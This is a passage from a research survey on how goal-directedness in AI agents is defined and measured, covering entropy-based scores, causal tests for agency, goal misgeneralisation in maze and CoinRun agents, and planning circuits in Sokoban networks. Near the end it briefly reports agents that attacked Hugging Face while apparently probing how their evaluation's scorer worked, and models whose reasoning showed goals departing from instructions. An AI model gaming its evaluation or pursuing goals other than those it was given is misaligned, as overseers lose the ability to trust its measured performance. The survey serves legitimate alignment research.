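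The attribution also depends on how the programs are weighted. One option is to weight each program by its length, halving the weight for each extra bit. A program for a device can contain a planner and a goal, so any agent can also be described as a device by adding the fixed length of the planner to the program. This limits how far the evidence can ever favour "agent". Another option is to penalise programs that take a long time to run. But the agent hypothesis isn't penalised for the time spent planning, so under this rule everything may look like an agent. Orseau and colleagues suggest penalising complicated goals more heavily to compensate.

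They call the resulting probability subjective because it reflects the observer's background knowledge and biases. McGregor and colleagues see their own theorem as a challenge to this approach. Any deterministic behaviour is optimal for some combination of goal and beliefs, so separating agents from devices depends heavily on the weights.

### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott and colleagues measure how much better an observer can predict a policy by assuming that it serves a given utility function. They call the measure maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. For a policy π and a utility function U, it is

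MEG_U(π) = max over m of E_π[Σ (log m(d | s) − log(1/n))]

The sum runs over the agent's decisions. At each one, d is the action the agent takes, s is the information available to it, and n is the number of possible actions. E_π is the average over what happens when the agent follows π.

Each m is a prediction of the agent's policy. For every level of expected utility that some policy can achieve, the observer considers the policy that achieves it while being as random as possible in other respects. Including every level allows a clumsy agent to count as pursuing a goal. The observer then keeps whichever m predicts best and subtracts the score of a uniform guess, log(1/n). For a single decision, these policies have the form

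m(d | s) ∝ exp(β × E[U | d, s])

A β of 0 means acting at random, and the larger β is, the more reliably the agent picks the best action.

In MacDermott and colleagues' example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or its right, with equal probability, and goes one way or the other. U is 1 if it gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't. Suppose it goes towards the cheese with probability 0.9. If m goes towards the cheese with probability q, its score is

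0.9 log q + 0.1 log(1 − q) − log(1/2)

This is highest when q is 0.9, which corresponds to β = log 3. The score is then −0.325 + 0.693, or about 0.37 nats (the unit of information used with natural logarithms). For a probability of 0.8, the same calculation gives 0.19, which matches the answer MacDermott and colleagues report. A mouse that always reaches the cheese scores 0.69, and one that reaches it half the time scores 0.

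The score is also 0 if the mouse gets the cheese whichever way it goes. Every policy then has the same expected utility, so the only m is a uniform guess.

Multiplying U by a nonzero constant or adding a constant doesn't change MEG, so the ambiguity left by choices between gambles doesn't affect the score. The multiplier can even be negative. A mouse that reaches the cheese only one time in ten also scores 0.37, because "it avoids cheese" predicts its behaviour as well as "it seeks cheese" predicts the other mouse's. Scores can range from 0 to the sum of log n over all the decisions, so an agent that makes more decisions can score higher.

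If the observer doesn't know U, MEG can be defined as the highest score for any utility function over some chosen set of variables. A theorem about this version concerns the time T at which the agent's preferences apply. Suppose the agent's decisions affect next week only through the state of the world tomorrow. Then the agent is at least as goal-directed towards tomorrow's state as towards next week's. To prove this, MacDermott and colleagues give each state s of tomorrow the utility

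U_tomorrow(s) = Σ P(t | s) × U_next week(t)

where the sum runs over next week's possible states t. Every policy has the same expected utility under both functions, so anything that the goal for next week predicts, the goal for tomorrow predicts too. This is convenient, because the observer doesn't have to wait a week for evidence. It also means that MEG can't show that the agent cares about next week and not tomorrow.

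MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure in CliffWorld, a grid of four rows and ten columns. The agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right without stepping off a cliff along the top row. Wind sometimes pushes the agent upwards. The reward is 10 in the goal square, −10 on the cliff and −1 elsewhere.

In one experiment, the agent followed the best policy but replaced a share of its moves with other moves. As that share rose from 10% to 80%, MEG for the environment's reward fell from 2.4 to 0.001. When the utility function was unknown and a small neural network was used to search for it, MEG fell from 26 to 0.1 over the same range.

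In the other experiment, the policies were optimal for the true reward, and the goal varied in size from one to four squares. MEG for the true reward fell from 37.8 with one square to 18.9 with four, because more policies do well when the goal is easier to reach. But MEG with an unknown utility function stayed between 32 and 35. The agent always headed for the nearest part of the goal, so a utility function that rewarded only those squares predicted its path better than the true one. An observer who picked the best-scoring function would therefore infer a narrower goal than the true one.

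With a one-square goal, the search scored 34.3, below the 37.8 for the known reward. The search may have got stuck before finding the best function, so its score is only guaranteed to be a lower bound. The simulations were small, and MacDermott and colleagues expect the calculation to be intractable in many larger ones.

### Scoring the two-room robot

The two-room robot whose wheels never slip makes two choices, so it has four possible sequences of choices. If U can be any function of the final state, the robot's MEG score is log(4/k), where k is the number of sequences that end in the same final state as the robot's own. Under the best prediction, each of those k sequences has probability 1/k, compared with 1/4 under a uniform guess.

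| The robot's choices | Rooms | Number of switches | Full histories |
|---|---|---|---|
| stay, stay | 0.69 | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| stay, switch | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.39 |
| switch, stay | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.39 |
| switch, switch | 0.69 | 1.39 | 1.39 |

With full histories, every robot gets the highest possible score. MacDermott and colleagues note that every deterministic policy is likewise maximally goal-directed towards its own actions, so they don't think it would be very informative to measure how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it writes. A poor choice of variables can also make the score too low, if the agent is pursuing something the observer didn't measure.

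Under the room description, every robot scores 0.69, including the one that failed the earlier test, which stays in whichever room it is in. MEG does not detect the conflict between that robot's choices because it counts only the situations the robot actually gets into. If a coin toss decides the starting room, the robot that always stays ends up in each room half the time and scores 0, while one that always goes to room 0 still scores 0.69.

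This limitation matters for learned agents, which may face new situations after training. MacDermott and colleagues point out that two almost identical policies can get very different scores if they differ at the start and so spend their time in different places. They suggest that deliberately changing the agent's situation might separate real goals from ones that only happen to fit its behaviour.

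### Would the system adapt?

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe may be optimal for stopping the water, but it isn't an agent by this definition, because it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider. Kenton and colleagues object that Orseau and colleagues' method could mistake the rock for an agent, because the method considers only what a system actually does.

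In one example, a mouse in the middle of three squares chooses to go left or right on ice. It moves in the direction it chose with probability 0.75, and the cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Choosing right gets it the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and choosing left with probability 0.3. An experimenter then changes the probabilities so that the cheese is usually on the left, and lets the mouse learn this over many trials. If the mouse starts choosing left, its behaviour depends on where the cheese is.

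To test whether the mouse cares about its position for its own sake, the experimenter can also make the chance of getting cheese independent of where the mouse ends up. If the mouse then stops responding to changes in the ice, its position mattered only as a means to the cheese. Kenton and colleagues prove that such experiments identify the decisions and goals correctly under certain assumptions, including that agents always choose optimally.

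In the fridge example, the observer can likewise move the food to a cupboard and give the agent a chance to learn this. If the agent starts going to the cupboard, it probably wanted food. If it keeps going to the fridge, the observer needs another explanation.

The definition is awkward for learned agents because it generally counts the training process as an agent but not the policy it produces. An ordinary thermostat isn't an agent by this definition, because it wouldn't adapt if the heater started cooling the room. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known the heater would do that, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. Kenton and colleagues treat reinforcement learning in the same way. Training produces different policies in different environments, but a finished policy is frozen, so it generally wouldn't adapt.

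A frozen policy can still respond to changes that it observes, if training prepared it for them. Whether this counts as adapting depends on whether the observer treats those changes as changes in how the world works or as ordinary inputs. MacDermott and colleagues criticise this part of the definition because it requires the observer to label some variables as "mechanisms", which control how other variables behave, but doesn't explain what makes something a mechanism. They show that essentially the same model of the mouse contains an agent with these labels but not without them.

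The level of detail can also change the number of agents. Many reinforcement learning systems consist of an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which predicts how much reward each action will bring. Kenton and colleagues model the actor's goal as following the critic's advice and the critic's goal as making accurate predictions. This detailed model has two agents, neither of which has reward as its goal. A coarser model that leaves out the critic's predictions has one agent, which is trying to get reward. Kenton and colleagues regard both models as accurate, but the coarser one makes it easier to see that the system as a whole is trying to influence its environment. An analyst who used the detailed model and forgot to treat the actor as an agent would wrongly conclude that the system wasn't trying to do so.

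### Reference frames and counterexamples

Abel and colleagues argue that this is true of agency in general. They adopt an account on which an agent has a boundary separating it from its surroundings, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour to pursue that goal. They argue that whether a system meets each condition depends on a choice the observer makes, and they call the four choices together a reference frame.

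They use an example from the physicist Niels Bohr to show that boundaries depend on such a choice. A stick in someone's hand can count as part of the person or part of the surroundings, depending on what the person is doing with it. Similarly, the boundary of an agent that uses a neural network could include the whole network or only its last few layers. They rely on Kenton and colleagues' point that what counts as the source of an action depends on the variables in the model. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees fits the goal of doing so, and one could even describe a rock as trying to convince everyone that it is a rock. Whether a policy adapts also depends on what we count as adaptation. A policy that gives a fixed response to each input adapts if we count any change in its output, but not if we count only changes in the rule.

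Abel and colleagues argue informally, leaving a precise definition of frames and a proof to future work. They also describe the observer's choices as arbitrary, but their examples show only that more than one choice is plausible. An observer can still have good reasons for preferring one. For example, an engineer who wants to know what a thermostat will do if someone replaces the heater has a reason to include the heater in the model.

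Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Several of their arguments are counterexamples to MEG. In one, the mouse's grid contains no cheese, so every strategy is equally good for getting cheese. They argue that wandering at random is therefore indistinguishable from looking for it. They raise the same problem with a stone that can't move.

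MEG is 0 in both cases. Rajcic and Søgaard accept this in a footnote but reply that 0 is also the highest possible score when there is no cheese, so it doesn't show that the mouse lacks the goal. They are right, and the mouse might well be searching for cheese it wrongly believes is there, like the agent at the empty fridge. But MacDermott and colleagues present MEG as a measure of evidence, and note that a lack of evidence for a goal isn't evidence that the goal is absent.

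In another counterexample, a black hole replaces the cheese and swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. Rajcic and Søgaard argue that whether the mouse counts as goal-directed depends on how we model the situation. By our calculation, if the only outcome is "in the black hole", the score is 0 because the mouse's choice makes no difference. If falling in from the left and falling in from the right are separate outcomes, and U can assign them different values, a mouse that always goes left scores 0.69.

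Their point about how finely to specify a goal is harder to answer. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese might want that piece or any piece, and might want to eat it or just to stop being hungry. An experimenter can tell any two of these goals apart with a test in which they would lead to different actions, such as offering bread that is just as filling. But however many tests the experimenter runs, some more specific goals will fit the mouse's behaviour in all of them and still differ in what they would lead it to do in other situations.

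Looking inside the system may not help either. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained classifiers to tell from the weights which task a network had learned, but the classifiers did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge that other classifiers might have succeeded, so this is weak evidence that goals are missing from the weights.

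### Relative or subjective?

Velocity also depends on a frame of reference. A passenger sitting on a train may be moving at 100 km/h relative to the track while not moving relative to the seat. Velocity is still not a matter of opinion, because everyone who measures it correctly in the same frame gets the same answer.

The definition of a future-state maximiser is relative in this sense. Once we state the description, the time T, the available policies and the world model, whether a policy maximises some non-constant utility function is a matter of fact. Two observers who disagree about the robot that always switches may both be right, if one is describing rooms and the other is counting switches. MEG is relative in the same way. Rajcic and Søgaard object that such a measure reveals only the relation between a system and the framework used to model it, but people can be wrong about that relation,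 just as they can be wrong about the passenger's speed, which is also a relation.

Goal-directedness scores can't be converted between descriptions the way velocities can be converted between the train's frame and the track's once we know their relative velocity. A finer description can never lower the MEG score when U is free, for the same reason that a future-state maximiser still counts as one under a finer description. But a score of 0.69 for rooms is compatible with a score of either 0.69 or 1.39 for the number of switches, so we have to look at the policy to find out which.

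Even with a fixed description, behaviour may not determine a unique goal. McGregor and colleagues' system can be assigned many combinations of goals and beliefs. Orseau and colleagues' method produces a single probability, but it depends on how the observer weights the hypotheses beforehand, which is subjective in the ordinary Bayesian sense. With the length-based weights, observers' predictions of what a system will do next will mostly converge given a long enough record of its behaviour. They can still disagree about whether to call it an agent, because "agent" and "device" hypotheses may make the same predictions.

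People also choose frames for a purpose. Someone who wants to know whether the train will hit a car on the crossing measures the train's speed relative to the track, because the car is standing on the track. For learned agents, Abel and colleagues suggest that predictive or explanatory power might similarly guide the choice of frame, but they regard it as an open question which principles for making that choice are defensible.

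## What have experiments found about the goals of trained agents?

Most experimenters who study the goals of trained agents train an agent in situations where two goals call for the same actions, then test it where the goals call for different actions.

### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 points for reaching the coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall, so an agent whose goal was to get the coin would have earned the same reward as one whose goal was to reach the end.

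In the tests, Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place within the agent's reach. The agent still got past the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and went on to the end of the level. The goal "reach the end" predicted this behaviour better than "get the coin" did, although only the coin had ever earned a reward.

In goal misgeneralisation, an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them for something other than the intended goal. Other agents fail because they lose their skills, for example by getting stuck. To tell the two failures apart, one experiment applied Orseau and colleagues' comparison of "agents" and "devices" to a small grid, with every accessible square as a possible goal. The comparison gave a 0.9999 probability of being an agent to a policy that went to the goal's old location after the goal had moved, and a probability of 0.07 to a policy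 that had memorised one route and moved at random elsewhere.

An agent that ignores the coin may still run into it on the way to the end. In a later study, *CoinRun* (2023), the standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of test levels, and a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The standard agent may have done slightly better only because it had learned to avoid monsters, lava and getting stuck.

"Reach the end" is ambiguous too. The agent might have been moving right, or it might have been heading for the tall wall that always stood beside the coin. Langosco and colleagues distinguished these goals by letting the agent walk through the wall. An agent whose goal was to be at the wall would stop there or come back to it. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right.

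The agent has separate actor and critic components. The critic predicted the most reward when the agent was just left of the wall, and the presence of a coin made no clear difference to its predictions. An observer who inferred the agent's goal from these predictions would therefore have expected it to stay at the wall. Kenton and colleagues' detailed model, in which the actor's goal is to follow the critic's advice, doesn't fit the agent's behaviour in the new levels either.

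"Move right" can still mean two things. The agent might act to end up as far right as possible, which would be a preference about a future state, or it might favour moving right at each step, wherever that leads. Passing through the wall is consistent with both. A level where the agent has to walk left first to end up further right could distinguish them.

In another of their experiments, the agent learned to pursue the means to a goal in place of the goal itself. It had to collect keys and use them to open chests, and only opening a chest earned a reward. During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key let the agent earn more reward. In the tests there were twice as many keys as chests, and the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, even though half the keys were useless and collecting them only delayed the reward.

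### How much variety does training need?

Training on more varied levels can correct the goal. Langosco and colleagues found that agents became much better at pursuing the coin when it was placed randomly in just 2% of the training levels, and more variation helped further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), by Shah and others, replicated the original result and then varied the range of coin positions instead. An agent trained with coins spread evenly over the last 20% of the level could find coins anywhere in the level.

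An agent can also learn the wrong goal when its training includes some variation. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent in a maze game to reach a piece of cheese that was always in the top right corner. When they moved the cheese, the agent still went to the corner. They then trained other agents with the cheese at random positions in a region around the corner, so that the corner no longer perfectly predicted where the cheese was. Agents trained with larger regions did better in the tests, but they kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

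*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) gives a mathematical explanation of why a few exceptions may not be enough. Standard training optimizes average reward. Suppose the cheese is in the corner in 99.9% of mazes, and an agent loses 1 point for going to the wrong place. A policy of always going to the corner loses only 0.001 points on average. If training stops once the agent is within 0.01 points of the best possible average, it may stop at this policy.

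The proposed remedy is to minimise the agent's largest regret across mazes. Its regret in a maze is the best achievable expected reward minus its own expected reward. The corner-seeking policy has a regret of 1 in mazes where the cheese is elsewhere, however rare such mazes are, so it can't pass a test that requires the largest regret to be below 0.01. The study proves general versions of both results. The remedy works only if training can produce the exceptional mazes, so someone has to allow for the relevant difference in advance.

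Experience without rewards may also help. In *CoinRun*, one agent explored 50 of the new levels, mostly by moving right, without receiving any information about reward. It then got the coin in 71.70% of 50,000 other levels, compared with 59.13% for the standard agent.

### Colour and shape

In the maze and in CoinRun, the two possible goals were an object and a place. Langosco and colleagues also tested two descriptions of the same object. They trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line at random positions in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. The agent went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials, leaving out cases where it had to cross the red line to get there. So "reach the yellow thing" predicted its choices better than "reach the diagonal line".

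In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) examined this result by training more than 1,000 agents in a simplified version of the maze and running them for over 10 million episodes. They concluded that the agents had learned to detect the goal through one colour channel. A digital image stores separate red, green and blue values for each pixel, and yellow combines red and green. An agent that looked for high values in the green channel would go to a yellow gem and ignore a red line, but it would also go to a green object.

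The channel an agent relied on was arbitrary. When Ramanauskas and Şimşek repeated the same training with a different random seed, which changes only the chance elements of training, the resulting agent could have different preferences. A few agents behaved very differently from the rest only because of their seed. A designer who knows the reward, the training levels and the algorithm may therefore not know which goal a particular agent has learned.

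Rajcic and Søgaard give the example of a mouse that learns to search for cheese but is only aware of looking for something yellow. They argue that cheese can still be its goal, because an agent's environment partly defines its goal. By the same reasoning, an agent that relies on the green channel could have the yellow line as its goal, since that channel picked out the line in training. But someone who wants to predict what the agent will do with gems and red lines needs the description in terms of channels.

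### Ranking 276 pairs of objects

Brown and Young (2026) measured such preferences more systematically in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. They trained 12 agents, one for each combination of three colours and four shapes, to reach an object with that combination, such as a red cross. They then trained copies of each agent on a second goal, chosen from eight objects, which gave another 96 agents.

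To test the agents, Brown and Young added a new colour and two new shapes, for a total of 24 objects and 276 possible pairs. They ran each of the 108 agents through 100 mazes for every pair and counted how often it reached each object first. Training had not rewarded the agents for choosing consistently between two objects, since each training maze contained only one.

They then checked whether each agent's choices fitted a single score s for each object, with

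P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(s_B − s_A))

For the scores to fit, an agent that chooses A over B 73% of the time and B over C 73% of the time must choose A over C 88% of the time. The scores can't fit an agent that usually chooses A over B, B over C and C over A. Brown and Young fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict which object the agent would reach more often in each remaining pair. The predictions were correct for 89.73% of those pairs.

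So these agents have approximately consistent preferences over kinds of object, including some they had never seen. This result could have turned out otherwise, unlike the fact that some utility function over full histories fits every policy. But the scores are averages over many mazes, so they don't show whether an agent's choice depends on other things, such as which object is closer.

In Brown and Young's experiments, shape usually influenced the agents' choices more than colour did, the reverse of what Langosco and colleagues found with gems and lines. Brown and Young attribute this to their use of a convolutional network, a type of network that earlier research had found to favour shape. Together, the two results suggest that neither preference holds for agents in general.

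Agents also went on valuing features of their first goal after training on a second. If the two goals shared a feature, the agent valued that feature more, and the new feature less, than it would have otherwise. Brown and Young explain these effects with a model in which an object's value is the sum of its features' values, and training on an object adjusts those values until they add up to a fixed total.

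For simplicity, suppose this total is 1 and all features' values start at 0 and change at the same rate. Training on a red cross gives red and cross a value of 0.5 each. A black cross then already has a value of 0.5, so training on it adds only 0.25 each to black and cross.

| Goals in training | Red | Black | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Red cross, then black cross | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
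| Black cross, then red cross | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 |

After training on the red cross and then the black cross, this agent would prefer a red ring to a black ring, even though the black cross was its most recent goal. If it had trained on the black cross first, it would prefer the black ring.

In the full model, agents can learn some features faster than others, and training on one feature can affect the value of another. The model has 57 parameters, which Brown and Young fitted to 298 agents, including some that had trained with distracting objects in the maze. When they fitted the model only to agents with one stage of training, it also predicted the preferences of agents with two. A version that left out the order of training did almost as well, so order accounts for only a small part of the differences between agents.

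All these agents had the same kind of network and learned by the same algorithm in simple mazes. Brown and Young also trained each agent with only one random seed. They argue that the large number of similar agents makes up for this, but given what Ramanauskas and Şimşek found, any one agent's preferences may be partly due to chance.

### Moving the cheese inside the network

Behavioural tests can only distinguish between goals that the experimenter has thought of. Another approach is to look for the goal inside the network. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, 2023) studied a network that Langosco and colleagues had trained to find cheese in the top right 5 × 5 squares of a maze.

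Mini and colleagues first looked at the network's behaviour in about 5,000 mazes where it had to choose, at some square, between a path to the cheese and a path to the corner. It reached the cheese in 71.4% of them, so "it goes to the corner" describes the network poorly, and "it goes to the cheese" is only somewhat better. They could predict its choice 82.4% of the time from three distances: the distance from the corner to the cheese, the straight-line distance from the choice point to the cheese, and the number of steps along the path from the choice point to the cheese.

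Mini and colleagues conclude that the network has several goals and that the situation determines which one it pursues. The straight-line distance to the cheese affected its behavior even after they accounted for the number of steps, which can be large when the cheese is just behind a wall. This counts against attributing a single goal to the network, with cheese worth less the further away it is. If the network cared only about where it ended up and how long it took to get there, the straight-line distance should make no difference. They suggest that seeing cheese nearby triggers the network to pursue it.

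Mini and colleagues then examined the network's activations, the numbers it computes while processing an image. About halfway through the network, these numbers form 128 grids, called channels, each roughly corresponding to a map of the maze. When the researchers moved the cheese, the high values in 11 of the channels moved with it.

To find out whether the network used this information, the researchers replaced the values in the 11 channels with values from another maze. The network's most probable move at the choice point changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place. So the channels influence behaviour mainly through the location of the cheese, although they also carry some other information.

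Mini and colleagues could redirect the network by changing one of its 32,768 activations at that layer. When they set an activation in one cheese-tracking channel to a high value, the network often ignored the real cheese and went to the part of the maze corresponding to that activation.

Editing the channels gave only partial control over where the network went. In small mazes, the geometric mean probability of the moves leading straight to the chosen square was 0.647 after editing one channel and 0.695 after editing all 11. Moving the actual cheese worked better than either edit, which suggests that other parts of the network also track the cheese. It was also easier to direct the network to squares near its usual route to the top right corner.

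The experiment gives better evidence of an internal goal than behaviour alone, because it identifies a part of the network that represents the cheese's location and affects where the agent goes. It doesn't show that the network has preferences in Byrnes's sense, which would require it to consider possible plans. A network that steered the agent towards wherever these activations were high, without considering plans, would respond to the edits in the same way.

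Rajcic and Søgaard tried and failed to identify a network's task from its weights, and they cite this failure to argue that networks don't encode their goals directly. They add that different networks, and even different parts of one network, may pursue the same goal in different ways. The 11 redundant channels fit the claim about parts of one network. Mini and colleagues did succeed, but at an easier task. They knew what they were looking for, and they studied one network's activations, in channels that line up with the maze, instead of the raw weights of many networks.

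### Plans in Sokoban

Researchers have found better evidence of planning in agents that play Sokoban, a puzzle where the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull a box, so one wrong push may make the puzzle impossible to solve. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent whose designers gave it no world model or planning procedure. They count an agent as planning if it forms sequences of possible future actions, evaluates their predicted consequences and acts on the results.

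They looked for two concepts that such an agent might use for each square of the board:

- the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square, if it ever does
- the direction in which the agent will next push a box off the square, if it ever does

Both concepts describe what the agent will do later, so the current board doesn't show them directly. Bush and colleagues trained linear probes, simple classifiers that use weighted sums of the agent's activations, to predict them. The probes did far better than classifiers trained on the board. Drawn as arrows, the predictions mostly formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The agent seemed to extend these routes forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and to replace routes that turned out to be blocked.

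The probes might have detected information that the agent didn't use. To test this, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short and a long route to the same result. The agent normally takes the short one. They changed the agent's activations to represent "never" on the short route and the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. They then counted how often the agent solved the level by the long route. As a control, they made changes of similar size in random directions in activation space.

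| Layer changed | Agent's route | Random control | Box's route | Random control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The trained probes did better on average than the random controls in every layer, though the controls varied widely between runs. The decoded plans became more accurate when Bush and colleagues gave the agent more time by forcing it to stand still for its first five steps. During training, the plans appeared at about the same time as the agent's ability to solve more levels with extra thinking time.

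Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of how such plans arise in another Sokoban network with the same design. They could read its plans without probes, because high values in certain channels show which way the agent will push a box or move from each square. They identified 59 of these "path channels" among the network's 96 channels.

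Stopping the path channels from carrying information from one step to the next reduced the share of levels the network solved by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%. The number of channels doesn't fully explain the difference, because doing this to 37 randomly chosen path channels still reduced the share by 41.3%.

Taufeeque and colleagues also edited the activations to make the agent take a different action. This worked in 86.3% of cases for the box channels and 53.2% for the agent channels, compared with 82.5% and 20.7% for earlier probes. They explain that the probes had also picked up channels that were correlated with the plan but didn't cause the behaviour. Editing the agent channels worked less often than editing the box channels because those channels matter only when the agent isn't pushing a box.

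The network builds a plan in several stages:

1. It marks the first squares of possible routes next to the boxes, the agent and the targets.
2. Its connections extend each route by a few squares at a time, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values, which spread back along a route and remove it.
4. If two routes for a box conflict, the one with the higher values suppresses the other.

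Researchers used their understanding of this process to help the network solve a 40 × 40 level, although it had trained only on boards of 10 × 10 squares. They multiplied the strength of the connections that extend routes by 1.4.

It also let them distinguish two descriptions of the agent's goal. The agent takes whichever route connects a box to a target first. This is usually a shorter route, so "minimise the number of steps" describes its usual behaviour well, as one would expect given that it lost 0.1 points for every step in training. But the agent doesn't choose a route for its length, which the values in the path channels don't reflect. Taufeeque and colleagues used the way it chooses to make it take the longer of two routes.

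The researchers present the network as an example of a mesa-optimiser, a trained system that pursues a goal through internal reasoning. The network's learned way of evaluating routes differs from the training reward, though the difference is harmless in this case. The researchers also found the main parts of this reasoning process in four other networks trained from different random seeds.

This agent is much more like Byrnes's planner than the maze network is, since it compares possible courses of action and keeps the ones that lead boxes to targets. But Bush and colleagues' interventions changed only the route, and the boxes still reached the targets, so the experiment didn't test rival descriptions of what the agent was trying to achieve. They also found signs of planning in an agent playing a simplified version of Pac-Man and in another type of network, but they say it is still unknown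 whether agents in general learn to plan.

### Language models

Goals are harder to separate in language models, partly because they usually depend on instructions. MacDermott and colleagues point out that a measure of goal-directedness can miss this kind of goal if the description of the world leaves out the instruction. Suppose an agent is told "left" or "right" with equal probability and always obeys. If the description includes only where the agent ends up, no utility function predicts its choices better than chance, so its score is 0. Adding the instruction to the description raises the score to the maximum, 0.69, because a utility function that rewards ending up on the instructed side predicts every choice.

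A language model can also fail at a task because it lacks the ability, so failure is poor evidence about its goals. Rajcic and Søgaard describe a method by Everitt and colleagues (2025) that tries to separate ability from goals. It measures a model's abilities in controlled tasks, then calculates how well the model would do if it used them fully. For example, if a model can do each of two steps correctly 90% of the time when it does them separately, and the steps are independent, it should complete both about 81% of the time. A rate of 50% would suggest that it wasn't fully using its abilities, although it might instead lack the ability to combine the steps.

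False beliefs can cause failures too. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) examines this in GPT-OSS-20B, a language model navigating to a goal on a grid. The researchers trained probes to decode a map of the grid from the model's activations, then judged its moves by that map instead of the real grid. A move away from the real goal might be the best move according to the decoded map if that map puts the goal in the wrong place.

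This could help with the ambiguity at the empty fridge, where the same behaviour fits different combinations of beliefs and desires. If an observer can find out independently what the agent believes, fewer goals will fit the behaviour. But this works only if the decoded map is the one the model uses, and Taufeeque and colleagues' Sokoban results show that probes can pick up information that doesn't affect behaviour.

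Brown and Young studied sequences of goals because developers also train language models in several stages, some of which are meant to shape the models' values. They cite a study by Betley and colleagues showing that further training on a narrow task can make a language model misaligned much more broadly. Brown and Young's model has so far been tested only on maze agents, and it assumes that an object's value is the sum of its features' values, which may not hold for more complicated goals.

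Some researchers have read the reasoning that language models write out and reported goals that depart from the models' instructions. Rajcic and Søgaard object that the results are more subjective because people have to interpret these texts, and that we don't know how often the same behaviour would occur in practice. They recommend observing models in realistic simulations.

Even when agents are clearly pursuing a goal, their behaviour may fit more than one description of it. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, judged in August 2026 that the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face seemed to be trying mainly to understand how their evaluation's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. One could distinguish the motives in a simulation by telling the agents how the scorer works and checking whether they still look for the answers.

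## Should the description come from the agent's own concepts?

In the examples so far, the observer chose to describe the world in terms of rooms, switches or coins. One could instead take the description from the agent, by counting two states of the world as the same outcome if the agent values them equally. Dust would then be part of the description for a robot that values a clean kitchen more than a dusty one, but not for a robot that values both exactly the same.

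Suppose the agent's evaluation gives each fully detailed state s a value u(s). The principle puts s and s′ in the same class exactly when u(s) = u(s′). If u is 2 for a clean kitchen, 1 for a dusty kitchen and 0 for every other state, there are three classes, no matter how many ways the dust can be arranged. A coarser description can't represent this u, and a finer one adds distinctions that don't affect u.

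Requiring the description to come from the agent's own concepts would exclude many of the attributions that fine descriptions allow. The robot that always switches rooms maximises the number of switches if the state includes a counter. But under this requirement, the observer couldn't use the counter to describe the robot as a maximiser if nothing in the robot evaluates the count.

### Planning and reacting

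If the agent is a planner in Byrnes's sense, the observer can look for the differences between states that affect how it scores the predicted results of its plans. Some differences affect the plan without affecting these scores. A robot that only wants to be in the kitchen may plan differently when its battery is low, because a flat battery would leave it in the hall. It needs the battery level to predict where it will end up, but not to score being there. To separate the two uses, the observer should compare states at the final time T, when the battery can no longer affect where the robot ends up.

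The principle gives no description for an agent that only reacts, because such an agent has no predicted results to score. For example, a robot trained to roll through doorways sorts its camera images by the movement they trigger, and two images that trigger the same movement may come from places of very different value. If the robot rolls forward in both a hall and a corridor, that doesn't show it would be equally satisfied to end up in either.

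Some trained agents have a separate component that scores situations, but those scores may not control what the agent does. The CoinRun agent's critic predicted the most reward beside the wall, but the agent went straight past the wall. The scores can supply the description only if they influence the agent's choices.

### Telic states

Amir, Niv and Langdon (2024), in *States as goal-directed concepts*, start with a goal and derive the states from it, instead of taking the states as given. For example, a hungry person sorts objects by whether they are edible, while a cold person sorts the same objects by whether they give heat. *Goals and the Structure of Experience* traces the idea to Dharmakīrti, a Buddhist philosopher of about the seventh century, who held that people group things under a concept because the things serve the same purpose. Someone who wants to drink may count several different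 objects as cups.

The construction has four steps:

1. An experience is a finite sequence of observations and actions.
2. The agent's policy and its environment together give every possible experience a probability.
3. A goal is a ranking of these probability distributions, with ties allowed.
4. All the distributions that tie with one another form a class, called a telic state, from the Greek word for an end or purpose.

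A ~ B means that A and B are each at least as good as the other. The set of telic states is Δ(H)/~, where Δ(H) is the set of all probability distributions over experiences. Each telic state is a class of distributions that are equally good.

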